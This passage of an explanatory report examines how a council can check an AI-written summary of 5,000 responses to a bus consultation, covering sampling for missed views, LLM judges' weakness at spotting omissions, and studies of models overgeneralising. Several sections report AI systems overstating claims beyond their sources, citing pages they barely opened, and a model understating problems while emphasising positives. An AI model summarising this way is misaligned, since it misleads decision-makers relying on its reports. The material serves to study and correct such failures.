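Similar gaps occur in practice. Forrest cites a 2024 comparison in which the elusion test overestimated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in several cases. In a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, the test put recall at 100%, while an expert's review of a random sample from the whole collection put it at 64%. Forrest works for an e-discovery company and has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests. But the arithmetic is sound, and courts in the Uber and insulin pricing cases have required samples from all three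 piles.

A council could make the same mistake by sampling only the responses under "other" and "no reason given". Staff would be assuming that the system had sorted everything else correctly, and they would miss the responses from the 25 people without smartphones that were filed under a broader theme. Sampling only uncited responses also leaves a gap, though a smaller one, because the report may quote the praise from a response and leave out the complaint. The reviewer can close this gap by reading the 120 cited responses in full during the citation check.

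The definition of a miss also has to be different for the bus consultation. Nearly all of the 4,880 uncited responses are relevant, but the report's themes cover most of them. A response should count as a miss only if it makes a point that could affect the decision and that none of the report's claims cover.

### How many uncited responses to read

The 100 people without smartphones make up 2.05% of the 4,880 uncited responses. If a share p of the responses express a view, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is approximately:

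(1 − p)ⁿ

For 150 responses this gives about 4.5%. The exact figure is 4.3%, because nobody reads the same response twice, so the sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one person without a smartphone.

A reader may take a single mention as one person's difficulty but begin to see a theme after three. A sample of 150 responses has only about a 60% chance of including at least three mentions. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 responses, which would include six from the 100 people on average.

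Department for Transport staff took an average of 160 minutes per hundred responses, a pace at which 150 responses take four hours and 300 take eight. They were checking themes against each response, so reading only for missing points might be faster. The Scottish reviewers typically spent 23 seconds on an answer, and at that pace 300 would take a little under two hours.

The larger sample isn't always necessary. A single mention is enough to uncover the theme if the reader then searches all 5,000 responses for "smartphone", "app" and "mobile". With that search, the four-hour sample works almost as well as the eight-hour one. Following up every lead takes discipline, though, because a sample of 150 will also contain many complaints that turn out to be one-offs.

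Suppose the readers go through 300 responses and find nobody who mentions a particular problem. They can work out how common it could still be by setting the chance of such a result to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 300 = 1%

If a sample of n uncited responses contains no examples of a view, the share of all uncited responses expressing that view is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the bus consultation, 1% of the uncited responses is 49 people.

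This bound applies to one view at a time. If the report had left out 20 different views, each held by 49 people, a sample of 300 would probably miss at least one of them. But if the readers find no missing views at all, the 1% bound applies to all missing views combined, which is a much stronger result.

The rule also assumes that readers notice every example they read. If they notice only 80%, the bound rises to 3 ÷ (0.8 × 300), or 1.25%, which is 61 people. For a 95% chance of noticing three people without smartphones, they would need to read about 375 responses instead of 300.

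Finding a missing view takes far less reading than estimating how common it is. Suppose readers find eight people without smartphones in a sample of 385 uncited responses. The best estimate is about 100 such people across all the uncited responses, but the true number could be from about 45 to 200. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) points out that vendors like to describe a sample of 385 as having "a margin of error of ±5% at a 95% confidence level", which makes the results look more precise than they are. A methods note should instead state how many responses staff read and what they found.

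Adding the theme to the codebook and re-sorting the responses gives a proper count, but testing whether the model found most of the relevant ones is expensive. In an example from *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021), a random sample needs at least 22 relevant documents before a review can miss one and still pass. That is the number needed for 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%. With one relevant response in 50, the council would have to read about 1,100 responses, which would take 29 hours. ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size appropriate for TAR* makes the same point about lawsuits, where sampling becomes a burden when relevant documents are rare. (TAR is technology-assisted review, the use of software to find them.)

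### Starting with the leftover categories

A response record can make the search much quicker, because the 600 responses it lists under "other" and "no reason given" include 75 of the 100 from people without smartphones.

| Where staff read | Responses there | People without a smartphone | Responses read | Chance of finding at least one | Chance of finding at least three | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
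| All uncited responses | 4,880 | 100 | 150 | 96% | 60% | 4 hours |
| All uncited responses | 4,880 | 100 | 300 | 99.8% | 95% | 8 hours |
| Leftover categories | 600 | 75 | 50 | 99.9% | 96% | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Uncited responses with a theme | 4,280 | 25 | 300 | 84% | 25% | 8 hours |

Sampling 50 responses from the leftover categories works as well as sampling 300 from all the uncited responses. Once staff know about the problem, they can search for the other 25 people by keyword, or add a theme and re-sort the responses.

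The shortcut works only if the model uses a leftover category for responses that don't fit elsewhere. In Scotland, Consult hardly ever used "Other", even where the human reviewers did. If the bus system had done the same, it might have put many more of the 100 people under a broader theme, and reviewers could have mistaken the empty leftover categories for a sign that nothing was missing.

Some views may never reach the leftover categories. Suppose 25 blind passengers can't use the booking app with their screen readers, and the system files every one of them under "booking is difficult". Reading the responses in "other" would not find them. The last row of the table applies here too, so 300 responses would probably include at least one of these passengers but would have only a one in four chance of including at least three. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 1,000 responses, or 27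 hours of reading. Following up single mentions is therefore especially important in this part of the data.

Staff can improve the odds by sampling from a theme that seems likely to contain something the summary left out. If "booking is difficult" contains 250 responses, reading 50 of them gives about a 91% chance of seeing at least three of the 25 blind passengers. This works only if someone suspects the right theme, so it should supplement the random sample of everything else.

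In about a day and a half, the council could read 50 responses from the leftover categories and 300 from the uncited responses that have a theme. If 350 is too many, halving the larger sample to 150 still gives about a 60% chance of reading a response from at least one of the blind passengers.

### What a sample won't find

A sample small enough to be practical will probably miss a view held by only one or two people. If 300 responses are drawn at random from 4,880, any particular response has only a 6% chance of being included, and raising that chance to 95% would mean reading 95% of the file. Yet one response can matter a great deal, for example if a driver points out that the new buses are too heavy for a bridge on the route.

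Other checks are better for cases like this. The bus council could have experts read every submission from bus operators and disability groups, as the Independent Water Commission did with its long submissions. It could also search all the responses for words connected with safety, the law or factual errors in the plan. These checks could still miss an unexpected point that an individual makes in ordinary words.

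Readers also have to recognise new points. Someone who has just studied the model's ten themes is likely to read "I can't book, I've no smartphone" as another example of "booking is difficult". Forrest raises a related problem in legal review, where readers may be biased if they know that someone has already rejected every document they are checking.

To reduce both risks, the council can give the sample to people who haven't seen the report and hide the category the system assigned. It can also mix the leftover responses with the others. The readers note each response's points in a few words. After they finish, someone pools the notes and compares them with the report. This takes longer than ticking boxes on a list of themes, but it prevents such a list from influencing what the readers write down.

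### Saturation and when to stop

Qualitative researchers often stop collecting data at saturation, the point at which new data yield no new themes. Contrary cases can show that they haven't reached it. *A specific method for qualitative medical research* treats a case that differs completely from the emerging account as a reason to conduct more interviews.

In a consultation, the responses have already been collected, so the reader has to decide how many to read. The Department for Transport's advice to keep reading until no new themes appear is a saturation rule, and its value depends on how many responses in a row must add nothing new before the reader stops. After 20 such responses, by the same calculation as before, up to 14% of the remaining responses could still contain a point the reader hasn't seen. After 50 the figure is about 6%, and after 150 it is 2%.

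Even these figures are slightly optimistic if a reader stops after the first run of passages with nothing important in them, because a long read gives many chances for such a run to occur by luck. It is safer to choose the sample size beforehand and add another batch of fixed size if the first contains something important.

Saturation also depends on how finely the reader divides the subject. Someone who sorts responses into ten broad themes will stop seeing new ones after a few dozen responses, while someone who records each practical obstacle separately might still be finding new ones after 300. Before accepting that a sample is saturated, the person approving the report should look at the readers' notes. If a reader wrote only "booking problem", they may have read responses from several people without smartphones and counted none of them as new.

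## Using a second model to look for omissions

A team might read only 350 of the 5,000 bus responses, but a language model can read them all. The council might therefore give a model the responses and the draft report and ask what the report omits. In tests, models have been poor at finding omissions, and much worse at this than at spotting false statements. They do better if they first list what the source contains and then check the summary for each item, but they still miss most omissions.

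### Asking what is missing

Fox and colleagues ran the most thorough test, using notes of medical consultations. They built 500 pairs, each consisting of a complete note and a copy with one planted error. In 298 pairs the copy lacked a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it had an added or altered fact. An LLM judge, a language model asked to evaluate another model's output, then read the transcript and the note.

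The researchers tried eight versions of the judge, which varied in three ways: whether the prompt asked about accuracy alone or also about missing information, whether the judge gave a yes-or-no answer or a score out of 10, and whether it judged each note once or eight times. The first measure was how often the judge rated the flawed note below its complete twin, with ties counting as half, so guessing would score 0.5. The eight versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

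In real use, the judge has to assess each note without a complete version to compare it with. The yes-or-no version that asked about missing information flagged 40% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones. The best of the versions that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Fox and colleagues then tried three remedies. Asking a judge eight times helped slightly. Telling a judge explicitly to report omissions raised its detection rate from 13% to 26%, but it still gave a false alarm on 12% of complete notes. They also used GEPA, software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better, but the apparent gains disappeared on notes it hadn't used.

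These judges had to answer without reasoning first, to keep costs down. With a large reasoning budget, one of the plain prompts raised its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. A Gemini model with the same prompt and minimal reasoning flagged 20% of notes with an omission and 2% of complete ones. The simple question therefore works better than the main results suggest, and models released since may answer it better. But the Gemini model was still far better at catching false content than missing content.

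*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that judged whether a medical chatbot's answers were complete. Their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen incomplete answer gets a worse score than a randomly chosen complete one, was between 0.49 and 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to review more than 90% of all answers. Worked examples and more detailed criteria changed how many answers the models flagged but didn't make them better at identifying the incomplete ones.

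### Missing lines in poems

The weakness also appears outside medicine. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. A basic file-comparison program could do this almost perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second with 70%.

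When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of removing lines, the three models they tested found nearly all of the insertions in the poems. The researchers suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism a model uses to find the parts of a text that bear on what it is writing. A missing line leaves nothing for this mechanism to find. Scores rose by 36% on average when a marker showed where each missing line had been, which supports this explanation. A council can't add such markers to a summary, because it would have to know already where the gaps were.

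Newer models may do better, but there is little evidence either way. The website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still lists only the original 14 models, and no score for a 2026 model seems to be public.

Even perfect scores wouldn't show that a model can find what a consultation summary leaves out. Comparing a text with the original line by line is enough to find a missing line, but a summary is supposed to reword and shorten what people wrote.

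### Listing first, then checking

What helped in the medical study was replacing the open question with many small closed ones. The method, which Fox and colleagues call a pipeline, has four steps:

1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the important facts. It found about 39 per consultation.
2. A second model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
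3. A model looks for each fact in the note and records whether it is there.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

GEPA had produced a prompt based on much the same idea, which told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check each one. Without a reasoning budget, the judge had no room to do this. When the researchers gave it one, the same prompt became their most sensitive detector.

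| Method | Flagged when a fact was missing | Flagged when the note was complete | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question about accuracy and completeness, asked once | 40.3% | 31.8% | Not listed |
| Pipeline that lists facts, then checks each one | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Single prompt that lists and checks, with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

The pipeline detected 40% of critical omissions, and the single prompt detected 59%. The single prompt is also cheaper, but it flags an omission only by giving a score below 10. The pipeline names the missing fact, which is far more useful to someone who has to correct a report.

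The list of facts accounted for only part of the improvement. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its result on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Separate verdicts on each fact raised it to 0.79. Averaging those verdicts into a single coverage score removed most of the benefit, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes an average. The bus report's F1 of 0.95 hid the smartphone problem in the same way.

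Both methods failed on omissions where the note dropped the main statement of a fact but still mentioned it elsewhere. For example, a finding might be missing from the examination section while the diagnosis still referred to it. The pipeline caught none of the 57 such cases and the single prompt caught four. A careful reader of the whole note would find the fact, but the remaining mention was nearly always under a different heading, where someone who consulted only the relevant section wouldn't see it. A consultation report has the same problem if it mentions people without smartphones on page 30 but not in the executive summary.

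These results call for some caution because Fox and colleagues work for a company that sells evaluation software and designed the pipeline themselves, although they have released the benchmark and prompts. The detection rates also changed a great deal on real notes. On 261 notes written by commercial products, the pipeline flagged 52% of those with a confirmed omission and 22% of those that a review panel had cleared. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%, respectively. Some of the cleared notes may have had omissions that the panel missed. Still, anyone who uses such a method has to find out how often it raises false alarms on their own documents.

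### Changing the source to see whether the summary depends on it

Two other methods avoid asking a model what is missing or what matters. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) starts with a fact that someone has already chosen and replaces it in the source with a false alternative, such as "two thirds" for "three quarters". The summary stays the same. A language model then calculates how probable the summary's words are given each version of the source. If the summary states the fact, its words should be less probable given the altered source.

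For a summary S of T words or word pieces, s₁ to s_T, and a source X, the average log probability is:

ℓ(S | X) = (1 ÷ T) × Σ log p(s_t | X, s₁, …, s_{t−1})

If X′ is the altered source, the change is:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

The omission score is −Δ, averaged over up to three alterations. A high score means that changing the fact made little difference, so the summary probably leaves it out.

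On 80 pairs of meeting summaries in which one summary included the fact and the other left it out, the AUROC was 0.764 to 0.825 across four small open models. The best method that only compared texts reached 0.640. The score depends on the chosen fact, because applying alterations meant for other facts lowered the AUROC to about 0.54. It also depends on wording, since the AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.62 when Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of rephrasing the fact without changing its meaning.

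This is an interesting way to study summaries, but it would be little help to the bus council. Someone has to choose the fact first, and a person who has thought of smartphones can search the report for the word. Changing one response would leave 99 others making the same point. The method also needs word-by-word probabilities for an existing text, which many commercial models don't provide.

### Learning importance from past summaries

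The other method uses a model to choose which facts to look for. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's record a clinician would reflect in the summary. For a new patient, this model picks the 100 sentences most likely to belong in the summary. A language model then checks whether the AI-written summary covers each one, and the software lists any that are missing.

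Two clinicians reviewed the top ten suggestions for each of 25 admissions, without knowing which method had produced them. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 when a language model judged importance instead. The omissions that both clinicians confirmed averaged 2.8 per summary, compared with 0.7 when the language model judged importance. Checking a summary cost between 3 and 13 cents. Many of the suggestions were good, but these figures don't measure how many omissions the method missed, which would have required reading about 580 sentences per admission.

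Lin and colleagues acknowledge that past summaries may not contain everything important. This is a serious objection to using the method for consultations. If earlier reports rarely mentioned people who couldn't use a digital service, a model trained on them would learn to treat such comments as unimportant. It would then rank the 100 bus responses low and never check whether the new report covered them. The model would make this mistake more confidently the more consistently past analysts had neglected a group.

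Few councils have thousands of past reports to learn from. A national government might, but it should check the model's choices against responses that people have read with the decision in mind.

### Adapting the method to a consultation

Listing and checking is the most promising of these approaches for the bus council, because it doesn't need a chosen fact or an archive of old reports. Nobody seems to have published a test of it on a public consultation. An adapted version could work like this:

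1. Give a model the proposal and one response at a time, without the report. Ask it to list every separate point, including personal circumstances, with the exact words.
2. Merge points that mean the same thing, and keep the ID numbers of the responses behind each one.
3. For each merged view, ask whether the report states it, states it only in more general terms, or leaves it out. Require the sentence from the report that justifies the answer.
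4. Send a person every view that the report leaves out or generalises, with the number of responses and a few examples.

The model shouldn't see the report in the first step, because it might fit each response into the report's ten themes. It should read one response at a time, because models are worse at making complete lists than at judging single items, and a two-sentence response contains few points to list. In the word tests by Chen and colleagues, the largest model had an F1 of about 0.77 when it judged one word at a time and 0.48 when it had to list all the words that fitted.

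Suppose the model finds 8,000 points in the 5,000 responses, and merging reduces them to 300 views, 60 of which appear in the report. A person then reads the other 240. Nearly all of these omissions will be harmless, like the names of stops where the bus runs late. At 30 seconds each, reading them would take two hours, half the time needed to read a random sample of 150 responses.

A yes-or-no flag for a whole consultation report would be useless, because every such report leaves something out. A crude version of the method in the medical study had this problem. It listed about 62 facts per patient consultation, including many that no normal note would contain, and it flagged 99% of complete notes.

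This check also doesn't replace following the citations. The pipeline was much worse than an ordinary judge at noticing false content, because an invented claim doesn't remove anything from the list.

### Where the people without smartphones could disappear

Extraction is the first step where these responses can be lost. The original system filed 60 of the 100 under "no reason given", probably because a remark like "I don't have a smartphone" doesn't look like an opinion about buses. A second model could make the same mistake and list no points for those responses. Giving it the proposal should help, because the remark is only recognizable as an objection if the reader knows that passengers must book by smartphone.

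Random mistakes would do little harm at this step. If the model missed the point by chance in 30 of the 100 responses, it would still find it in the other 70 and add it to the list. This repetition doesn't help if the model misreads the same short sentence every time. Random mistakes could do more harm in a summary of a medical consultation, where the patient might mention an allergy only once.

Merging could then lose them. If "no smartphone" becomes part of "booking is difficult" and the report says that some people found booking difficult, the model will mark the whole group as covered. The council could reverse the order, checking all 8,000 points against the report first and merging only those the report doesn't fully state. This requires thousands more short requests, but the model then checks "no smartphone" separately.

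The check would also need to use the middle answer, "only in more general terms". In the medical study, the Gemini model used a similar middle category, but the main model did not when run without reasoning. A few test questions would show whether the council's model uses it.

Together, these losses can shrink a view without removing it. If extraction misses the 60 and merging hides the 25 people the system put under a broader theme, the list will show 15 people without smartphones instead of 100, and a reviewer may well dismiss 15 out of 5,000.

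That makes the judgment of importance the last place to lose them. With a long list, it's tempting to have a model grade each view and show people only the serious ones. Without written criteria, two leading models that graded the same medical details agreed at a kappa of only 0.18. With a written rubric, kappa was 0.66. The second test used a different pair of models and a different set of details, so the rubric may not deserve all the credit, but writing one is cheap. For the buses, it could be:

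> A point is critical if some people couldn't use the service, or if the point concerns safety, the law or a factual error in the plan. It is supporting if it could change a detail of the plan. Any other point is minor.

Under this rubric, the smartphone problem is critical even if only one person raises it. The council should write the criteria before it sees the list, so that nobody adjusts them to excuse what the report left out.

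Two models can agree on a grade and both be wrong. A physician who co-wrote the medical study re-graded ten facts whose absence had made the pipeline flag a note. The physician called only one of them critical at first, and six after looking at more of the context, though all ten seemed clinically relevant. Using the grades to sort the list would be safer than using them to shorten it, and with 240 views a person can read the whole list.

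### How far the medical results apply

The medical and meeting studies are good evidence about how models handle the task. Models that have trouble detecting one missing fact in a short note are unlikely to do better when comparing 5,000 responses with a report that rightly omits most of their content. Asking a separate question about each named view should help with consultations for the same reason it helped with notes.

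The detection rates don't carry over to consultation reports. Each altered medical note had one planted omission and one transcript as its source, and clinicians broadly know what a note should contain, whereas councillors may disagree about what belongs in a consultation report. The medical pipeline also never involved deciding whether two people with different problems were making the same point, so its results don't show how often merging would hide a view.

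The council could test the check by deleting a theme from a copy of the report, running the check on that copy, and seeing whether the theme turns up among the missing views. Repeating this with several themes, including the rarest, would give a rough detection rate. The rate would probably be too optimistic, because it would be based only on themes the first model found, while the council most needs to know about the views that model missed.

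### When both models miss the same thing

A second model is most useful if its mistakes differ from the first one's, and sometimes they do. In the study of the art therapy interview, Gemini found themes that neither GPT-4o nor Claude listed. In the medical study, the pipeline and the single prompt together flagged notes from 84 of the 112 consultations, compared with 77 for the single prompt alone. A model from another company is therefore worth trying.

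But models also share weaknesses. All 18 models that Zhu and colleagues tested represented outlying opinions less well than other opinions, and the gap was nearly the same for each model. In the medical study, neither model family could reliably flag a fact that remained in the summary but under a different heading.

Shared weaknesses can also distort a test. In the medical study, the model that listed the facts for the pipeline had also helped to build the answer key, so any kind of fact it always overlooked would have been missing from both without lowering the pipeline's score. Fox and colleagues checked for this on consultations where people had already written down the facts, and the model recovered 646 of 650. That is reassuring for medical facts, where people largely know what to list, but the result may not hold for other kinds of text, such as terse comments about a bus service.

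The council can use the notes its staff made when they read their sample to check for the same problem. A sample of 50 responses from the leftover categories would include about six people without smartphones. Someone should compare the readers' notes on each response with the points the second model listed for it. If the readers wrote "no smartphone" and the model listed nothing, the council can change the extraction prompt and run all 5,000 responses again.

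## Checking emphasis and how far the wording generalises

Even if the council adds "can't book without a smartphone" to its report, so that every theme is present, the report could still mislead readers. "Respondents welcomed the proposal" may still be on the first page, while the smartphone problem may be one line on page 30. Someone has to compare the sentences with the numbers behind them and decide how much space each view should get.

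### Comparing a claim with its numbers

For each claim that could affect the decision, the reviewer should write down who it is about, how many of them held the view, how strongly they held it, and how many people the council asked. The reviewer should do this before going back to the sentence in the summary.

| | What the data show | What "Respondents welcomed the proposal" implies |
|---|---|---|
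| Who? | People who chose to respond | The same |
| How many? | 2,600 | Nearly everyone |
| Out of how many? | 5,000 | Nothing |
| How strongly? | They supported it, some with conditions | They were pleased |

The revised sentence from the search for contrary cases passes this check because it makes clear that just over half of respondents (52%) supported the proposal, while 30% opposed it and 18% did neither.

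The three quotes under the original sentence would also fit under this one, because both versions imply that some people like the plan. Three genuine quotes from the 1,500 opponents would fit under "Respondents rejected the proposal". Three responses drawn at random would all be supportive only 14% of the time, so the quotes match the summary mostly because of how the system picks them.

The "out of how many" row needs the most care. The council asked all 5,000 people about the plan, but not whether they had a smartphone. A summary can accurately say that 100 respondents said they had no smartphone, but not that 2% of respondents have none, because others without one may have written about something else.

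Before drafting, the council should fix the meanings of words like "many" and "some" and print them in the methods note. With a small set of interviews, it's more honest to give a count, such as "four of the 15 people we interviewed", than a percentage, such as "27%".

Software can help with the counting. Malon (2023) proposed a score in *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization* based on how many product reviews agree with each statement in a summary, with no credit for trivial or repeated statements. The score is useful for filling in the "how many" row, but it is a bad target for the whole report because the easiest way to raise it is to include only common opinions. Human-written summaries scored only slightly better than random extracts from the reviews. A program that chose extracts to maximise the score got twice the human result, though this doesn't mean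 its summaries were better.

### Order, space, quotes and tone

A report can be slanted even if every sentence is accurate. Nine paragraphs on supporters' reasons and one on opponents' would give supporters 90% of the space, though they are only 63% of the people who took a side. The shares needn't match, because one side may have given more varied reasons, but whoever approves the report should be able to explain the difference. They should also be able to explain the order of the points, especially in the executive summary, which may be all that councillors read.

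The choice of quotes can favour one side too. If the report pairs a thoughtful paragraph from a supporter with an angry one-liner from an opponent, readers will draw conclusions about both groups. Choosing each side's quotes from ten of its responses, picked at random, makes such a mismatch less likely.

Softened language is harder to spot because it sounds professional. In Mahajan's example from the Canadian consultation, a prediction that AI would destroy the teaching profession became "concerns about job displacement". In the bus report, "Some respondents raised concerns about digital access" would similarly make people who can't catch a bus sound merely worried. Comparing the sentence with the bluntest response it covers usually exposes the problem.

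Another check is to reverse the numbers. If 52% had opposed the plan, would the wording have been "Respondents rejected the proposal" or "Views were mixed"? If it would have been "mixed", the original wording favours the council.

### How often AI summaries overgeneralise

Most of the evidence comes from summaries of scientific papers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it didn't say how many people or cases it applied to ("parental warmth is protective"), used the present tense, or recommended an action.

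The odds of a generalised conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves. The results varied greatly between models in a set of 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which contained a generalised conclusion.

| Model | Generalised summaries, simple request | Generalised summaries, request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
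| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely for every model in the table except Claude, and nearly doubled the odds overall. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this may resemble telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test that explanation. The prompt only told models not to introduce inaccuracies. A more specific instruction, such as "keep every number and say who it refers to", might work better.

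They also report that Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 100 summaries had a generalised conclusion, twice as many as among the abstracts.

Experts had also summarised the full articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which generalised about as often as the articles themselves. This is a demanding comparison, since a council officer with a deadline may not write as carefully as a specialist writing for other specialists.

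The study measured how a conclusion was worded, not whether the evidence justified it. "Coffee does not increase" a symptom counts as broader than "coffee did not increase" it, however good the evidence. A change of tense hardly matters in a consultation report, where "respondents support the plan" is no more misleading than "respondents supported the plan". But the most common change in the study was the loss of a quantity, and "Respondents welcomed the proposal" has the same problem because it doesn't say how many did.

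Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed scientific conclusions to 432 people and two chatbots. Overall, they rated unquantified present-tense statements as applying to more people than past-tense or hedged versions, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. Members of the public also read the conclusions more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. An analyst may therefore write a sentence with its limits in mind and not realise that councillors will read it more broadly.

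When the researchers asked how best to report a finding, most people preferred "this study suggests", and only 6% chose the bare statement ("XYZ is an effective treatment"). DeepSeek also usually preferred "this study suggests", but ChatGPT-5 chose the bare statement 52% of the time.

### Whether newer models do better

The models in the 2025 study are now old, but the problem persists. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems that search for documents and write a report with citations. For each main claim, one model searched the cited documents for support, and another searched for anything that limited or contradicted it. A judge model then scored the claim from 1 (faithful) to 5.

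Claims that scored 3 or more counted as materially overstated. Depending on the set of questions, they made up 23% to 32% of claims from two GPT-5.6 models, 45% to 54% from Claude Opus 5.5, and 85% to 93% from Gemini Deep Research. A human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's flags, so these figures are better for comparing systems than as exact error rates.

The systems overstated claims partly because they hardly read their sources. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the pages it cited. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave it the full documents and told it to match its claims to the evidence, its share of overstated claims fell from 61% to 25%. The GPT model's share fell from 29% to 12% in the same test. Giving the models only the documents or only the instructions helped much less. A model drafting the bus report should therefore get the counts and the full responses behind each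 claim, along with specific instructions about wording.

Checking in a separate step may also help. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) gave models 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6-Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers stated this plainly. Models also recognised most of their overstatements about related papers when asked to check those papers separately. Building the answer from these separate judgments raised Astra's rate of plain statements from 8% to 95%. Summarising opinions is a different task, but this result is a good reason to give a model one claim and its numbers in a fresh request and ask whether the sentence claims more than the numbers support.

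Rewriting can also make a tentative statement sound certain. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on rewording single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to increase the certainty as to reduce it. Claude 4.5 Haiku made 20% of the medical sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In a consultation, the wording may also change several times as responses become codes, themes, claims and an executive summary. The reviewer should compare the last version with the original responses, because each version may look accurate when compared only with the one before.

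No model setting seems to fix this. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a temperature of 0, which makes the output as predictable as possible, because the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. But Belem and colleagues found that models distorted certainty more when they always chose the most probable next word, which is much the same as using a temperature of 0. Both results could be right, since the first study measured scope and the second measured certainty.

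### Interviews and opinions

The evidence closest to a consultation comes from a study of diabetes care at 12 US community health centres. Ronaghi, Aveling and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis*, used GPT-4o to help analyse 167 interviews, and compared its work with a researcher's on six of them. Even when both chose the same quotes, the model often wrote as if one person's comment described the whole centre. The researcher had read every transcript from the centre, while the model was given only excerpts, which probably explains some of the difference. The study doesn't give a figure for how often the model overgeneralised in this way.

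The model also understated problems and emphasised what the centres were doing well. To correct for this, the team paired each question with another about barriers and challenges. This tendency is another reason for the bus council to analyse supporters' and opponents' responses separately. The council should also avoid asking the model questions that assume an answer, such as "Why do residents want on-demand buses?"

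A summary can also overgeneralise within a single interview. The summary that Subbiah and colleagues describe presented a man's whole life as revolving around addiction, when addiction was only one part of his story.

A related problem is that summaries of opinions make people seem to agree. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) used film reviews, in which critics directly contradicted each other about some aspect of roughly 40% of films. GPT-5 did reasonably well when left to reconcile the reviews itself, but some other models did much worse. Results were steadier when software first worked out the critics' overall verdict on each aspect and the model only put it into words.

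Settling the numbers before any writing starts would suit a consultation well. But the rest of the method would be a poor fit, because it uses a fixed list of seven aspects, such as plot and pacing, and looks for the compromise closest to all the reviews. Either step could easily lose a complaint made by 2% of people.

No one seems to have measured how often models overgeneralise in consultation reports. The task is probably harder than summarising a scientific paper, because a paper already has a carefully limited conclusion that the model only has to preserve, while 5,000 responses have no conclusion until someone writes one. But a council has counts, which make an overgeneralised sentence much easier to correct than one in a summary of a medical trial.

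### Giving minority themes room by numbers

Accurate wording doesn't settle how much prominence a view held by 2% of people should have. One answer comes from social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Under its principle of justified representation, if n people share a list of k items, any group of at least n/k people with similar preferences should get at least one item that represents them.

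With 5,000 respondents and 10 themes, n/k is 500, so the 100 people without a smartphone get no guarantee. The council would need to list 50 themes to give them one.

De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025), in *Question the Questions*, applied this principle to deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss an issue and propose questions for a panel of experts. There is time for only a few questions, so someone has to choose. A list of questions W fails the test if there is a group S of at least n/k people, and a proposed question q, such that:

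min_{i∈S} u_i(q) > max_{i∈S} v_i(W)

u_i(q) is how well question q represents person i, and v_i(W) is how well the best question on the list W represents them. The list fails if q would represent every member of the group better than the list represents any of them.

The researchers scored each list by taking the largest such group, even if it was smaller than n/k, and dividing its size by n/k. A score above 1 means that the list left out a group big enough to deserve a question. Human moderators' lists failed in 6 of 12 sessions. GPT-4o's lists averaged below 1 in 9 sessions, and the best of 100 attempts scored below 0.6 in every session.

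These scores are estimates based on embeddings. The researchers measured how similar a question was to the one a person had proposed, rather than asking participants how well it represented them. Picking the best of 100 lists by the same score also inflates the result.

If the 100 people without a smartphone are the largest group that the original bus report ignored, the report's score is 100 ÷ 500, or 0.2. That is better than any list in the study's main results, even though the report leaves out a problem that could change the plan. Justified representation is a good safeguard against ignoring 600 people with the same complaint. The council can't use it to decide which small groups matter, because the score is based only on the number of people ignored and doesn't reflect what would happen to them.

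### Giving minority themes room by meaning

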